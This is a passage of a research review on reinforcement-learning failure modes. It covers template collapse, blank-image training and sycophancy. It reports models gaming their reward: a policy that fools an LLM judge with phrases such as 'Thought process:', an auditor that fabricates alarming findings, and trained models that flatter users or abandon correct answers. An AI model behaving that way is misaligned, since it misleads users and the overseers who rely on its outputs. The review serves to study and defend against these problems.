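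$$\lVert g_{\text{task}} \rVert \le C\,\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(R \mid x)},$$

where $C$ is the typical size of the gradients being averaged. For a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the square root is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the success rate. It equals 0.5 when the model succeeds half the time and about 0.1 when it succeeds 1% or 99% of the time. Prompts that are much too hard or much too easy therefore teach the model little.

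The rest of the update usually consists of a KL term, which penalizes the policy for moving away from its starting model, and an entropy term, which rewards varied output. Both apply to every prompt, regardless of the reward the model received. According to Wang and colleagues, these terms dominate when the task gradient is weak and gradually erase the differences between the model's responses to different prompts.

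To check this, they sorted training prompts into six groups by reward variance and measured both parts of the gradient in each group. The task part grew steadily with reward variance, while the KL and entropy part stayed about the same. For the lowest-variance group, the main text describes the task gradient as nearly vanishing, but the caption to the measurements describes it as substantial with almost no useful signal. If the caption is right, random noise in the task gradient may do as much harm as the KL and entropy terms.

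Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular algorithm, could produce that because it divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards for the same prompt, which largely cancels the bound above. Suppose 15 of 16 Sokoban attempts earn −1, and the other also fails but uses one fewer action and earns −0.9. After the division, its advantage is about 3.9, the same as if it alone had solved the puzzle. *RAGEN-2* analyzes how this division amplifies noise when reward variance is low.

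A more direct experiment trained four copies of the model on Sokoban, each on a different quarter of the prompts ranked by reward variance.

| Prompts used for training | Success | Estimate of mutual information | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest variance | 21.1% | 0.95 | 2.02 |
| Second quarter | 19.5% | 0.93 | 1.53 |
| Third quarter | 10.7% | 0.81 | 1.41 |
| Lowest variance | 11.0% | 0.73 | 1.87 |

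The estimated mutual information falls from row to row, but entropy doesn't follow the same pattern. Training on the upper half gave about twice the success of training on the lower half, which is good evidence that prompts with varied rewards are better for training.

It is weaker evidence for the rest of the explanation. The KL term pulls the policy towards its starting model, which does respond to prompts, and Wang and colleagues themselves argue that a policy close enough to that model will keep similar mutual information. The entropy term is a more plausible cause of templates, since maximum-entropy output would be random text unrelated to the prompt. Yet in one comparison, mutual information fell sharply in the ordinary run but held steady in runs that used KL or entropy regularization as a countermeasure.

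### Choosing prompts by reward variance

Wang and colleagues' proposed remedy, called SNR-aware filtering after the signal-to-noise ratio, is to skip prompts from which the model learns little. At each step, the model makes several attempts at every prompt, and the program ranks the prompts by how much their rewards vary across attempts. It keeps the highest-ranked prompts until they account for a set share of the total variance, usually 90%. If four prompts have variances of 5, 4, 0.5 and 0.5, the first two reach 90% and the other two are left out of that update. In one Sokoban experiment, the filter kept an average of 3.2 prompts out of 8.

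Filtering raised the model's best success rate in 30 of the 40 comparisons that Wang and colleagues report across tasks, models and algorithms. It made no difference in two and lowered the rate in eight, by 3.0 percentage points at most. With PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, Qwen2.5-3B improved from 12.9% to 28.9% on Sokoban and from 67.0% to 77.9% on FrozenLake. The largest gain, from 19.5% to 79.0%, was on FrozenLake with a model that received the maze as an image. In a separate Sokoban experiment, filtering also reduced the time per update by 26% to 41% because the program processed fewer prompts.

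The exact size of these gains is uncertain. For much the same Sokoban setup, the reported success rate with filtering is 23.6% in one experiment and 38% in another. Spreading attempts across more prompts can also help. In two runs that each made 128 attempts per step, an unfiltered run with one attempt at each of 128 prompts reached 23.6%, the same as a filtered run with 16 attempts at each of 8 prompts.

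Success and mutual information don't always rise and fall together, as a comparison of ways to choose prompts shows. The next table gives each Sokoban run's best success rate, how often reasoning matched its own prompt at that point, and whether success ever dropped below 1%.

| Prompts kept | Best success | Correct matches | Dropped below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 17% | 54% | Yes |
| Those making up 90% of total variance | 38% | 84% | No |
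| Half with the highest variance | 44% | 89% | No |
| Half with the lowest variance | 29% | 47% | No |
| At least a fifth of the highest variance | 45% | 36% | No |
| Chosen by response length | 16% | 91% | Yes |

The run with the fewest correct matches had the best success rate, and the run with the most had the worst. Reasoning can depend on the prompt in ways that aren't useful, as with wall colour in the two-door room. The proposed mechanism also doesn't explain why training on the half with the lowest variance beat training on everything. Chance differences between runs may be part of the explanation.

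Filtering can fail when rewards depend on luck, because luck produces variance too. Wang and colleagues divide the reward into the average an attempt would earn and a random part with standard deviation $\sigma$. They then prove that the signal-to-noise ratio of the task gradient is at most

$$\sqrt{G}\;\frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(R \mid x)}}{\sigma}.$$

But the variance in the numerator includes the random part, so the fraction is at least 1 and the limit is at least $\sqrt G$, even for a useless prompt. The same proof works if the numerator contains only the variation in average reward between attempts. The limit is then zero when attempts differ only by luck, a result the argument depends on.

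The experiments fit this corrected version. Wang and colleagues varied how often outcomes in FrozenLake were random. Filtering helped when randomness was 50% or less, but its advantage disappeared at 80% to 100%.

Filtering also depends on some prompts having much more reward variance than others. In two Sokoban settings where the standard deviation of the variances was larger than their mean, filtering raised performance by 3.2 and 4.6 points. In a FrozenLake setting where it was a third of the mean, filtering lowered performance by 5.0 points. Wang and colleagues suggest calculating this ratio before training, although three settings are few to base a rule on. They also warn that a capable model could learn to make its rewards vary so that the filter keeps its prompts.

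### Training on blank images

In *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) used a method they call Hallucination-as-Cue to test whether a model that improves during training on pictures has learned to use the pictures better. They trained vision-language models with GRPO on about 2,100 geometry problems, most of which come with a diagram and some text. Some copies of the models trained on the correct diagrams. For others, the researchers replaced every diagram with a blank image or one from a different problem, or kept the diagram and removed the question text. They then tested all the models on normal problems from four other collections. The table gives the average accuracy.

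| Training | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.72% | 50.89% |
| Correct images | 44.74% | 53.52% |
| Blank images | 42.25% | 53.15% |
| Random images | 42.45% | 54.23% |
| Correct images, question removed | 42.34% | 53.51% |

Training on blank images gave the smaller model about half the improvement of normal training, and the larger model 86% of it. The larger model did 0.7 points better with random images than with the correct ones, though that difference might not recur in a second run. The blank-image result doesn't depend on such a small difference. It also held with two other training sets, where the larger model trained on blank images ended up within about half a point of normal training.

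A model can learn from a problem it can't properly see because the reward depends on the final answer and its format, not on how the model reached the answer. Before training, the larger model answered 9.7% of the geometry problems correctly with blank images, by guessing or using clues in the text. Training reinforced these attempts, some of which contained sound reasoning about the text, and the rate rose to 14.1%. Practice with the required answer format may also have contributed.

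The experiment shows that better scores on visual problems are not evidence that training improved the use of images. It doesn't show that the trained models ignore images. Zhang and colleagues tested this by blanking the images in the four collections:

| Model | Normal images | Blank images | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, untrained | 39.72% | 23.82% | 15.90 |
| 3B, trained on correct images | 44.74% | 26.12% | 18.62 |
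| 3B, trained on blank images | 42.25% | 25.45% | 16.80 |
| 7B, untrained | 50.89% | 29.20% | 21.69 |
| 7B, trained on correct images | 53.52% | 30.68% | 22.84 |
| 7B, trained on blank images | 53.15% | 31.54% | 21.61 |

Every model lost at least 15 points without the images, including those that had not seen a useful image during reinforcement learning. Those models must have kept the ability to use images from earlier training. Rewarding a model for using images may be necessary to teach the skill, but a few thousand problems without that reward did not remove it. The KL penalty, which discourages moving away from the starting model, may have helped preserve the skill.

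Zhang and colleagues conclude that this kind of training makes models rely more on text, but the drops don't support that, since they were slightly larger after normal training than before it. The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that training mostly improved reasoning about text. On one collection that sorts problems by where their information is, normal training improved the larger model by about 5 points on problems with most of the information in the text, and by less than 2 points on the two types that relied most on the image.

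### Rewards that a constant answer can earn

In template collapse and blank-image training, the reward gives a model little incentive to use its input. A reward can also favour an answer that does not depend on the input at all. Zheng and others demonstrated this in 2024 with "null models", which return the same text whatever the question. Several popular benchmarks used a language model to judge answers, and they wrote constant texts that caused the judge to rank them above real answers.

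People designed the null models' output, but a policy can also learn a trick like this in training. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a case in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. They were training a model to answer questions, with another language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, as the judge. The judge received the question, the correct answer and the model's response. The model earned a reward of 1 if the judge decided the response was right and 0 if not. During one run, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or parts of words). The model had begun to write only phrases that usually introduce a solution, such as "Thought process:", and the judge kept accepting them.

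Zhao and colleagues then gave ten such responses, including single punctuation marks and a blank space, to a range of judges. The results for one set of questions from many subjects show how much the judges varied:

| Judge | "Thought process:" accepted | "Let's solve this problem step by step." accepted | A blank space accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 67.0% | 70.5% | 49.7% |
| LLaMA3-70B | 73.0% | 59.8% | 76.8% |
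| GPT-4o | 28.9% | 23.8% | 9.4% |
| GPT-o1 | 3.4% | 2.2% | 0.3% |
| Claude-4 | 0.5% | 4.1% | 0.0% |

These judges are old, and current ones may have very different rates. The effect on training depends on how the rate compares with the reward for honest work. With Qwen2.5-72B as the judge, a model that always promises to solve the problem step by step would receive an average reward of about 0.705 on these questions. A model that answers 40% of them correctly and gets no credit for wrong answers would receive 0.4, so switching to the constant answer would raise its reward by about three quarters.

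Even under this reward, a model that could identify the questions it can solve would score higher than one that gives a constant answer, by answering those questions and using the opening phrase for the rest. But the constant answer is much easier to find and produces a high reward straight away. A model that gives it still fails by the definition used here, because the person asking needs an answer and the model's output is only a promise of one.

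This collapse looks different from template collapse. The reward drove the policy far from its starting model, as measured by the KL divergence. It is also easy to notice because the responses are short, whereas the templates in *RAGEN-2* were fluent and varied. Filtering by reward variance wouldn't necessarily help, because the variance would be high while the model was switching from honest answers to the trick.

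The obvious remedy is to train the judge to reject such responses. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each and labelled them all as wrong. They then trained new judges on these and 160,000 ordinary examples. On the questions in the table, the new judges accepted the ten responses at most 0.2% of the time, and they still agreed well with human judgements of real answers. On another set of questions, one of them accepted some of these responses about 5% of the time. Bigger judges were often easier to fool than mid-sized ones, and asking the judge to reason first or to vote several times did not reliably prevent errors. A judge trained to reject the ten known responses may also still accept others that nobody has tried.

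Even when the judge makes no mistakes, a model can earn reward by always giving the same answer if that answer is always correct in training. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. With their first two reward schemes, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it hadn't established. They then had a judge compare pairs of investigations, which was more robust, but they still had to include harmless targets to keep the auditor from raising too many false alarms. If every target has hidden bad behaviour, an auditor can accuse it correctly without looking at the evidence. With harmless targets in half of the training, the auditor scored 99.6 out of 100 on avoiding false alarms.

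A model trained on its own grades, with no separate judge, can also learn to give the same answer to different inputs. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, asked a small model to give each of its own answers a reward from 0 to 9 and trained it on those numbers. The 60 runs produced very different results. One run settled on a line that described a complete, well-structured draft worth full marks, and many of the trained models often answered "Yes" to any question. Zhong describes this as mostly a toy project, and it doesn't show how common such answers would be under a more careful reward.

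### More training or particular conditions

More optimization can make these problems worse. In the unfiltered Sokoban runs, mutual information fell as training went on, and the policy that fooled its judge learned to do so during training. But optimization pressure alone doesn't determine the outcome. The four Sokoban runs on different quarters of the prompts had different results despite using the same settings. Fifteen rounds of training on blank geometry diagrams left the models' use of images largely intact. Galozy's networks, described earlier, kept nearly all of their response to a cue unless training was severely skewed.

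As a policy improves during training, it starts to solve some problems on every attempt, and the rewards for those problems stop differing. Wang and colleagues found that the number of prompts with no reward variance rose during training, so a set of prompts that works well early in training can work poorly later.

More varied training may not solve this. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces trait selection decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, with total computation held fixed, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. One such strategy is reward-seeking, which means working out what the grader will reward and doing that.

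Training on more environments favors strategies that work in all of them over rules that work in only one. Suppose training consists of 1,000 updates spread evenly over 10 environments. A rule that works in only one environment is reinforced by 100 updates, while a strategy that works in all of them is reinforced by 1,000. With 100 environments, each local rule is reinforced by only 10 updates, and the general strategy still by 1,000. *Physics of RL* finds in a toy model that reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is very rare at the start, provided training is diverse enough. The rarer it is, the more diversity it needs, and the boundary between success and failure is close to a straight line when initial rarity and diversity are plotted on logarithmic scales.

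Whether variety makes a model more responsive therefore depends on what varies. Changing which door is correct makes always going left a bad strategy, but adding a hundred new subjects does nothing to discourage "Thought process:" if the same judge grades them all and mistakenly rewards the phrase in every subject. By the count above, variety would even make training more likely to favor the phrase. Unlike a model with constant output, a reward-seeking model depends closely on its observations, but mainly on those that reveal what the grader rewards, and it may neglect the ones that matter to the user.

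The evidence that reinforcement learning makes models more reward-seeking is mixed. Researchers at Apollo and OpenAI reported in July 2026 that, within a single training run, later versions of a model sided more with what they believed the grader wanted. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to reproduce this with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 was trained differently, so this doesn't refute the original result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't have this effect on every model.

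## Sycophancy as disregard for evidence

Sycophancy is siding with the user's stated or implied view beyond what the evidence supports. When people grade a model's answers, the user's existing opinion is often a good predictor of which answer will earn a high grade. A sycophantic chatbot neglects the facts of the case, but its verdict still changes when the user's opinion changes, so it isn't open-loop. It also differs from a model with template collapse, whose output hardly depends on the prompt at all.

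Let $V$ be the chatbot's verdict, $F$ the facts and $S$ the user's stance. For a sycophant,

$$I(V;F \mid S) \approx 0 \quad\text{and}\quad I(V;S \mid F) > 0.$$

Knowing what the user thinks helps us predict the AI's verdict even when we already know the facts, but learning the facts adds little once we know what the user thinks.

### Three advisers

Suppose a user has refused to pay a builder and asks a chatbot whether that was right. The user may lean towards yes or no, and the evidence may support the refusal or count against it. The table gives the verdicts of an honest adviser, a sycophant and a model that always answers yes.

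| User leans towards | Evidence | Honest adviser | Sycophant | Always agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I was right" | For the refusal | Right | Right | Right |
| "I was right" | Against it | Wrong | Right | Right |
| "I was wrong" | For the refusal | Right | Wrong | Right |
| "I was wrong" | Against it | Wrong | Wrong | Right |

If the four cases are equally common, the honest adviser has $I(V;F \mid S) = 1$ bit and $I(V;S \mid F) = 0$, and the sycophant has the reverse. Both quantities are zero for the constant model, which always agrees, because its verdict never varies. The sycophant and the constant model are each correct half the time, and the first two rows alone can't distinguish them. This is a problem for researchers because people who describe a dispute usually think they were in the right.

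Conditioning on the user's stance matters for the same reason as in the sign and guard examples. A sycophant's verdicts follow the user's stance, so if users lean the correct way 80% of the time, the verdicts have 0.278 bits of mutual information with the facts, even though the sycophant never uses the facts.

### When the user's opinion is good evidence

Users often know things that a chatbot doesn't, so the chatbot should give their opinions some weight. Suppose the chatbot has a document that contradicts the user, and such documents are right 80% of the time. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, the odds that the user is right are 1 to 4, or 20%. Suppose also that people in this user's position are right 60% of the time, and that their mistakes are independent of the document's. By Bayes' rule, the user's opinion multiplies the odds by $0.6/0.4 = 1.5$, which raises the probability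 to 27%. The chatbot should still disagree, but slightly less confidently. If the user formed the opinion by reading the same document, the opinion adds no new evidence and the probability should stay at 20%.

If the expert is right 90% of the time, the odds still favor the expert 9 to 4 when the document disagrees. The best adviser would therefore side with this expert whichever way the document pointed. Given the stance, its verdict would have zero mutual information with the facts, like the sycophant's. Low conditional mutual information is therefore a sign of sycophancy only where using the evidence could improve the verdict. The adviser's confidence should still depend on the document, at 97% if the document agrees with the expert and 69% if it doesn't.

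Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) varied the source of an opinion in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. They gave models multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a sentence that named one of the options, and measured how far the sentence shifted the odds towards that option. One sentence attributed the answer to a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time". A model should consider an option less likely when such a person picks it, but none of the sentences pushed any of the models away from the option it named. On a broad test of academic knowledge, a user who insisted on an answer generally moved the models more than a professor who specialized in the topic.

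A sentence that mentioned an option without endorsing it had between half and all of the professor's effect, so not all of this movement is deference. Because the experiment doesn't specify how reliable the professor is, it also can't show whether the models gave the professor too much weight.

### Moral conflicts told from each side

Many personal questions have no agreed answer against which to check a model's verdict. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by presenting the same conflict from both sides. It uses posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on whether the poster was at fault, and includes only posts whose authors the readers cleared. From these, GPT-4o selected the posts in which the other person was clearly in the wrong and rewrote them from that person's point of view, producing 1,591 pairs. Each model had to give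 a one-word verdict on each version, and its score is the share of pairs in which it cleared both narrators.

The rate averaged 48% across 11 models. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash had the lowest rate at 15%, followed by GPT-5 at 22% and GPT-4o at 40%. Llama-3-8B had the highest at 68%.

The score doesn't measure conditional mutual information, because a model that cleared 70% of narrators at random, without reading anything, would clear both sides in 49% of pairs. The models didn't approve of everyone, though. An earlier version of the work, *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), found that eight models cleared, on average, 42% of the posters whom readers had blamed.

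For the two-sided test, Cheng and colleagues argue that people would endorse only one side of a conflict, whatever their values, but they did not measure this. The Reddit readers saw only the original posts, and someone who read only the wrongdoer's account might also clear the wrongdoer. The researchers did measure people's responses on other parts of the benchmark. In response to 3,027 requests for advice, models offered emotional validation 72% of the time and people 22%.

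The one-sidedness of an account is also evidence, since narrators tend to leave out whatever counts against them. When Cheng and colleagues rewrote the posts in the third person, so that the user was no longer a party to the dispute, GPT-4o's rate fell only from 40% to 35%, and Llama-3.3-70B's rose from 67% to 68%. Much of what the test detects may therefore be trust in a one-sided story rather than a preference for the user.

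Wang (2026), in *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, found that 52% of the rewritten posts had lost important details. Using only faithful pairs lowered the measured sycophancy rate by 13 percentage points, though it remained substantial. GPT-4o was also told to change the closing question to whether "this person" was at fault. If a rewritten post kept that wording, clearing the same person twice would count as sycophancy. In the published examples, the question is about the narrator, so it's unclear how often this happened.

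Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, repeated the test with 1,000 pairs and newer models, querying each model through both the developer API and the consumer app.

| Model | Cleared both sides, programming interface | Cleared both sides, consumer app |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.1% | 20.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.1% | 38.3% |
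| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20.4% | 44.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82.3% | 43.0% |

Three of the four models cleared both sides much more often in the app than through the programming interface. Apps often add their own instructions, which may ask for warmth, but the study can't identify the cause. Most research on sycophancy uses the programming interface, so it may underestimate how much sycophancy ordinary users encounter.

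### How optimization amplifies a small bias

Developers usually turn a language model into an assistant partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the policy to earn a high predicted reward without moving too far from its starting point. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when this process increases agreement with users who are wrong.

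For a prompt $x$ and response $y$, the ideal result of the training is

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z_x},$$

where $r$ is the reward, $\beta$ is the optimization pressure and $Z_x$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over the starting model's responses. Let $A$ be 1 if a response endorses the user's false view and 0 if it corrects it. The average of $A$ after training is $\mathbb{E}[A e^{\beta r}]/Z_x$, with the expectation taken over the starting model's responses. Subtracting the average before training gives

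$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[A] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[A] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}\big(A,\,e^{\beta r}\big)}{Z_x}.$$

Agreement with the false view rises exactly when agreeing responses are overrepresented among those with high rewards. If $p$ is the starting rate of agreement and the pressure $\beta$ is weak, the change is about $\beta\,p(1-p)$ times the average reward of agreeing responses minus that of correcting ones. If the starting model never agrees with the false view, there is no agreement for training to amplify.

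The difference in reward comes from the people who compare responses. In the standard Bradley–Terry model, the gap in reward between two responses equals the log-odds that people prefer one to the other. Only comparisons between an agreeing response $y_1$ and a correcting response $y_0$ can separate the two groups, so the property of the data that matters is

$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y_1,\,y_0}\left[\ln \frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0)}{1 - P(y_1 \succ y_0)}\right].$$

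If the reward model can fit people's preferences exactly, $B(x)$ equals the difference in average reward. When it is positive, weak optimization increases agreement.

Suppose a model agrees with a false claim 20% of the time, and people prefer any agreeing response to any correcting one 60% of the time. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by $1.5^\beta$. Agreement rises to 36% at $\beta = 2$, 66% at $\beta = 5$ and 94% at $\beta = 10$, so a mild preference can produce a model that almost always agrees.

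Even if people prefer agreement in most comparisons, a few very persuasive corrections can outweigh many mild preferences for agreement. For example, if people favour agreement 60% of the time in nine of ten equally likely pairings but only 2% of the time in the tenth, the average log-odds of favouring agreement are slightly negative. Under strong optimization, the effect depends on the highest rewards rather than the averages, and its direction can reverse as $\beta$ grows.

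Shapira and colleagues tested the theory on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The endorsing responses earned the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the questions.

They then applied best-of-$N$ selection, which generates $N$ responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. As $N$ grew, agreement rose on questions where the reward favoured it and fell on the others. This confirms the link between reward and behaviour, but they didn't trace the reward models' errors back to the people who had compared responses.

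### A minimal correction

Shapira and colleagues also propose a remedy. Among all policies that endorse false views no more often than the starting model, they choose the one closest to the standard RLHF solution, as measured by the KL divergence. They prove that there is only one and that ordinary training reaches it with a corrected reward:

$$r_{\text{corr}} = r - \lambda A, \qquad \lambda = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}.$$

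Here $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{\beta r}$ over the starting model's agreeing and correcting responses, respectively. In the 60% example, $\lambda = \ln 1.5 \approx 0.41$, which cancels the advantage of agreement and returns the rate to 20%. The correction doesn't change the relative probabilities within each group, so training can still favour clearer or more helpful responses.

The penalty applies only when the user is wrong, so someone has to know the facts for each training prompt. It also needs a reliable detector of agreement, and a policy under strong optimization may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. Even if it works perfectly, the penalty only keeps sycophancy from rising above the starting model's level. Shapira and colleagues didn't test the penalty, but Papadatos and Freedman had shown in 2024 that a similar one reduced sycophancy under best-of-$N$ selection.

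The bias in real preference data seems to be small and uneven. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) compared preferred and rejected responses in three large datasets. In HH-RLHF, the preferred response was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a difference of 10.6 points. The difference was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, and it was often largest where agreement was appropriate. But for invalid moral claims, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. These figures are compatible with the amplification argument, since even a small bias can be amplified, but they suggest that the outcome depends heavily on whose preferences a developer collects.

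### Sycophancy before preference training

If models are sycophantic before preference training, that training can't be the only source of sycophancy. Yao and colleagues checked for this in 13 versions of five open models, most with 7 or 8 billion parameters. A base model has only learned to predict text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on example conversations, and preference optimization usually follows.

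They separated how firmly a model held its answer from how hard a suggestion pushed against it, which together determine whether the model changes its answer. Firmness is the lead, in log-odds, of the model's own answer over the suggested one. A push of 2 overturns a lead of 1 but not a lead of 4. Later training made the models' leads two to twenty times larger, so the models changed their answers less often even when a suggestion pushed just as hard. Counting changed answers would therefore understate these models' sycophancy.

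Every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt, and it ranked the sources in nearly the same order as the models trained from it. In ten comparisons between sources, repeated across models and datasets, the base and trained versions deferred more to the same source in 196 of 200 cases.

The results were different when a user objected in conversation. After the model had answered correctly, the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Base models mostly kept their answers, and almost always kept the firmly held ones. The finished models abandoned more than half of their loosely held answers and between 6% and 52% of their firmest. Abandoning an answer here can't be a reasonable response to new evidence about the question, because the objection contains no reason and no alternative.

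The models already tended to back down before preference training. In Tülu 3, the version with only supervised fine-tuning backed down most often, and preference optimization reduced the tendency. In OLMo 2, the tendency grew at every stage of training. The example conversations used for fine-tuning may have taught the models to back down, possibly because earlier assistants with the same tendency wrote some of them, but the study doesn't identify the cause. It also examined only the first letter of each answer, so models that reason at length may behave differently.

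Automated grading and personal information can make models more sycophantic. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model using judges told to emphasize values such as supportiveness, inappropriate agreement was 2.95 points higher than when the judges were told to play those values down. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points without further training.

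### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that was so sycophantic that the company withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was behaving badly. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

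The update had combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This fits the theory above, because average reward gaps combine in proportion to the weight of each signal. As an invented example, suppose the main signal favours correction by 0.3 and user ratings favour agreement by 0.5. With 20% of the weight on ratings, the combined reward favours correction by 0.14. With 40%, it favours agreement by 0.02, and optimization starts to push the model towards agreement. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and didn't publish an experiment that removed one change at a time.

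OpenAI's pre-release tests had mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. The company gave more weight to the users' ratings than to the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

### Measuring sycophancy without people

Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, object that "sycophancy" implies trying to win someone's approval, yet none of the studies they reviewed measured how people perceive the behaviour. They identify five ways of measuring it, from asking "Are you sure?" to giving the model a user's biography, and suggest calling it "agreeableness bias" unless people's perceptions of it have been measured. The choice of measure can reverse a conclusion. Klem and Peters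 note that Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic model on a test of factual agreement and the least sycophantic on *ELEPHANT*.

The best reply is that the definition used here concerns whether a verdict follows the user's stance more than the evidence warrants, regardless of motives or how the answer feels. An experimenter can test this by changing the stance while keeping the facts fixed. Users may be poor judges of sycophancy, since the people who tried the GPT-4o update liked it. The definition doesn't make results from different tests comparable, so a study still has to specify what it changed and what a good answer would have been.

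The objection has more force when an automated judge decides whether a response is too warm or too accepting. Klem and Peters had two people check such judgements. On responses where the two people agreed, they found that 30.1% accepted the user's framing uncritically, while the automated judge's figure was 51.8%.

In experiments described by The Decoder, participants who discussed a conflict with a sycophantic chatbot became more convinced they were in the right. When they wrote to the other person afterwards, 50% apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had used a non-sycophantic chatbot.

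## Agents that receive evidence and do not use it

A chatbot answering a single question usually has its evidence in the prompt, but an agent that works over many turns often has to gather it by questioning a user, running a search or opening a file. The agent can fail to seek evidence, receive it, update on it or act on it. In the two-door room, a policy might never ask the guard, or it might ask and miss the reply. It might also receive the reply "right" and still expect the prize on the left, or expect the prize on the right and walk left anyway.

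A wrong answer looks the same whichever step failed. Failures also compound across steps. If each of four steps works 80% of the time when the earlier ones have worked, the evidence affects the action in only 41% of cases.

### Poor questions and poor updating

*On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that have to ask for the information they need. In one of its tasks, MediQ, the agent gets a short description of a patient and a multiple-choice medical question. It then questions a simulated patient and updates its confidence in each option after every reply. The agent is rewarded only for its final answer.

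They divide the agent's behaviour into action selection (choosing what to ask) and belief tracking (updating on the reply). For MediQ, they measured action selection by how many new clinical facts each question brought out, and belief tracking by how much the correct answer gained on its closest rival. During training, reward rose, but the questions didn't bring out more facts and belief tracking improved only slightly. They call this information self-locking.

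Their explanation is that weakness in each skill hides the reward for improving the other. Suppose the two doors are equally likely to be correct. With probability $q$ the policy asks the guard which door to take, and otherwise it asks about the weather. If it gets a useful reply, it follows it with probability $u$. In all other cases it picks a door at random. Its average reward is

$$0.5 + 0.5\,q\,u.$$

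A small increase in $q$ raises the reward by $0.5u$ times the increase, and a small increase in $u$ raises it by $0.5q$ times the increase. If $q$ and $u$ are both 0.1, each slope is 0.05, a tenth of what it would be if the other variable were 1. A policy that asked the guard every time but kept $u$ at 0.1 would earn only 0.55, because it would ignore nine replies out of ten.

To test this, Zou and colleagues kept the questions and replies fixed and changed only what did the updating. When a hand-written rule or a stronger model did it instead of the agent, informative questions correlated much more reliably with high reward. The agent's own updating had therefore hidden the benefit of good questions.

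### How fast a locked agent can improve

Zou and colleagues also prove a theorem about agents that are weak at both skills. Let $I$ be how much the agent's questions would raise the probability of the true answer, on average, if a perfect reasoner did the updating. Let $C$ be the average total of all the upward moves in the agent's own confidence in the true answer. When both are below set thresholds, a small training update of size $\eta$ can raise them by at most

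$$\Delta I \le \eta\,\alpha\,C, \qquad \Delta C \le \eta\,(\beta_I I + \beta_C C),$$

plus terms that become negligible as $\eta$ shrinks. The constants $\alpha$, $\beta_I$ and $\beta_C$ depend on the problem. Improvement in asking is limited by how well the agent updates, and improvement in updating is limited by both skills.

The theorem needs many assumptions. The true answer stays fixed during a conversation and, together with the question, determines the reply. Expected reward depends only on the agent's final confidence in the true answer and varies smoothly with it. Harmful updates are equally likely whatever the agent asks. The average gain from any one question is at most a fixed multiple of $C$, and the information still available from any point onward is at most a fixed multiple of $I$. Small differences in confidence don't grow into large ones later, and the gradients are bounded.

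These limits allow exponential growth, so the theorem describes a slow start but doesn't rule out eventual escape. Halving the agent's starting level adds about $\ln 2/(\eta m)$ updates to the guaranteed minimum before it can escape, where $m$ is the larger of $\alpha$ and $\beta_I + \beta_C$.

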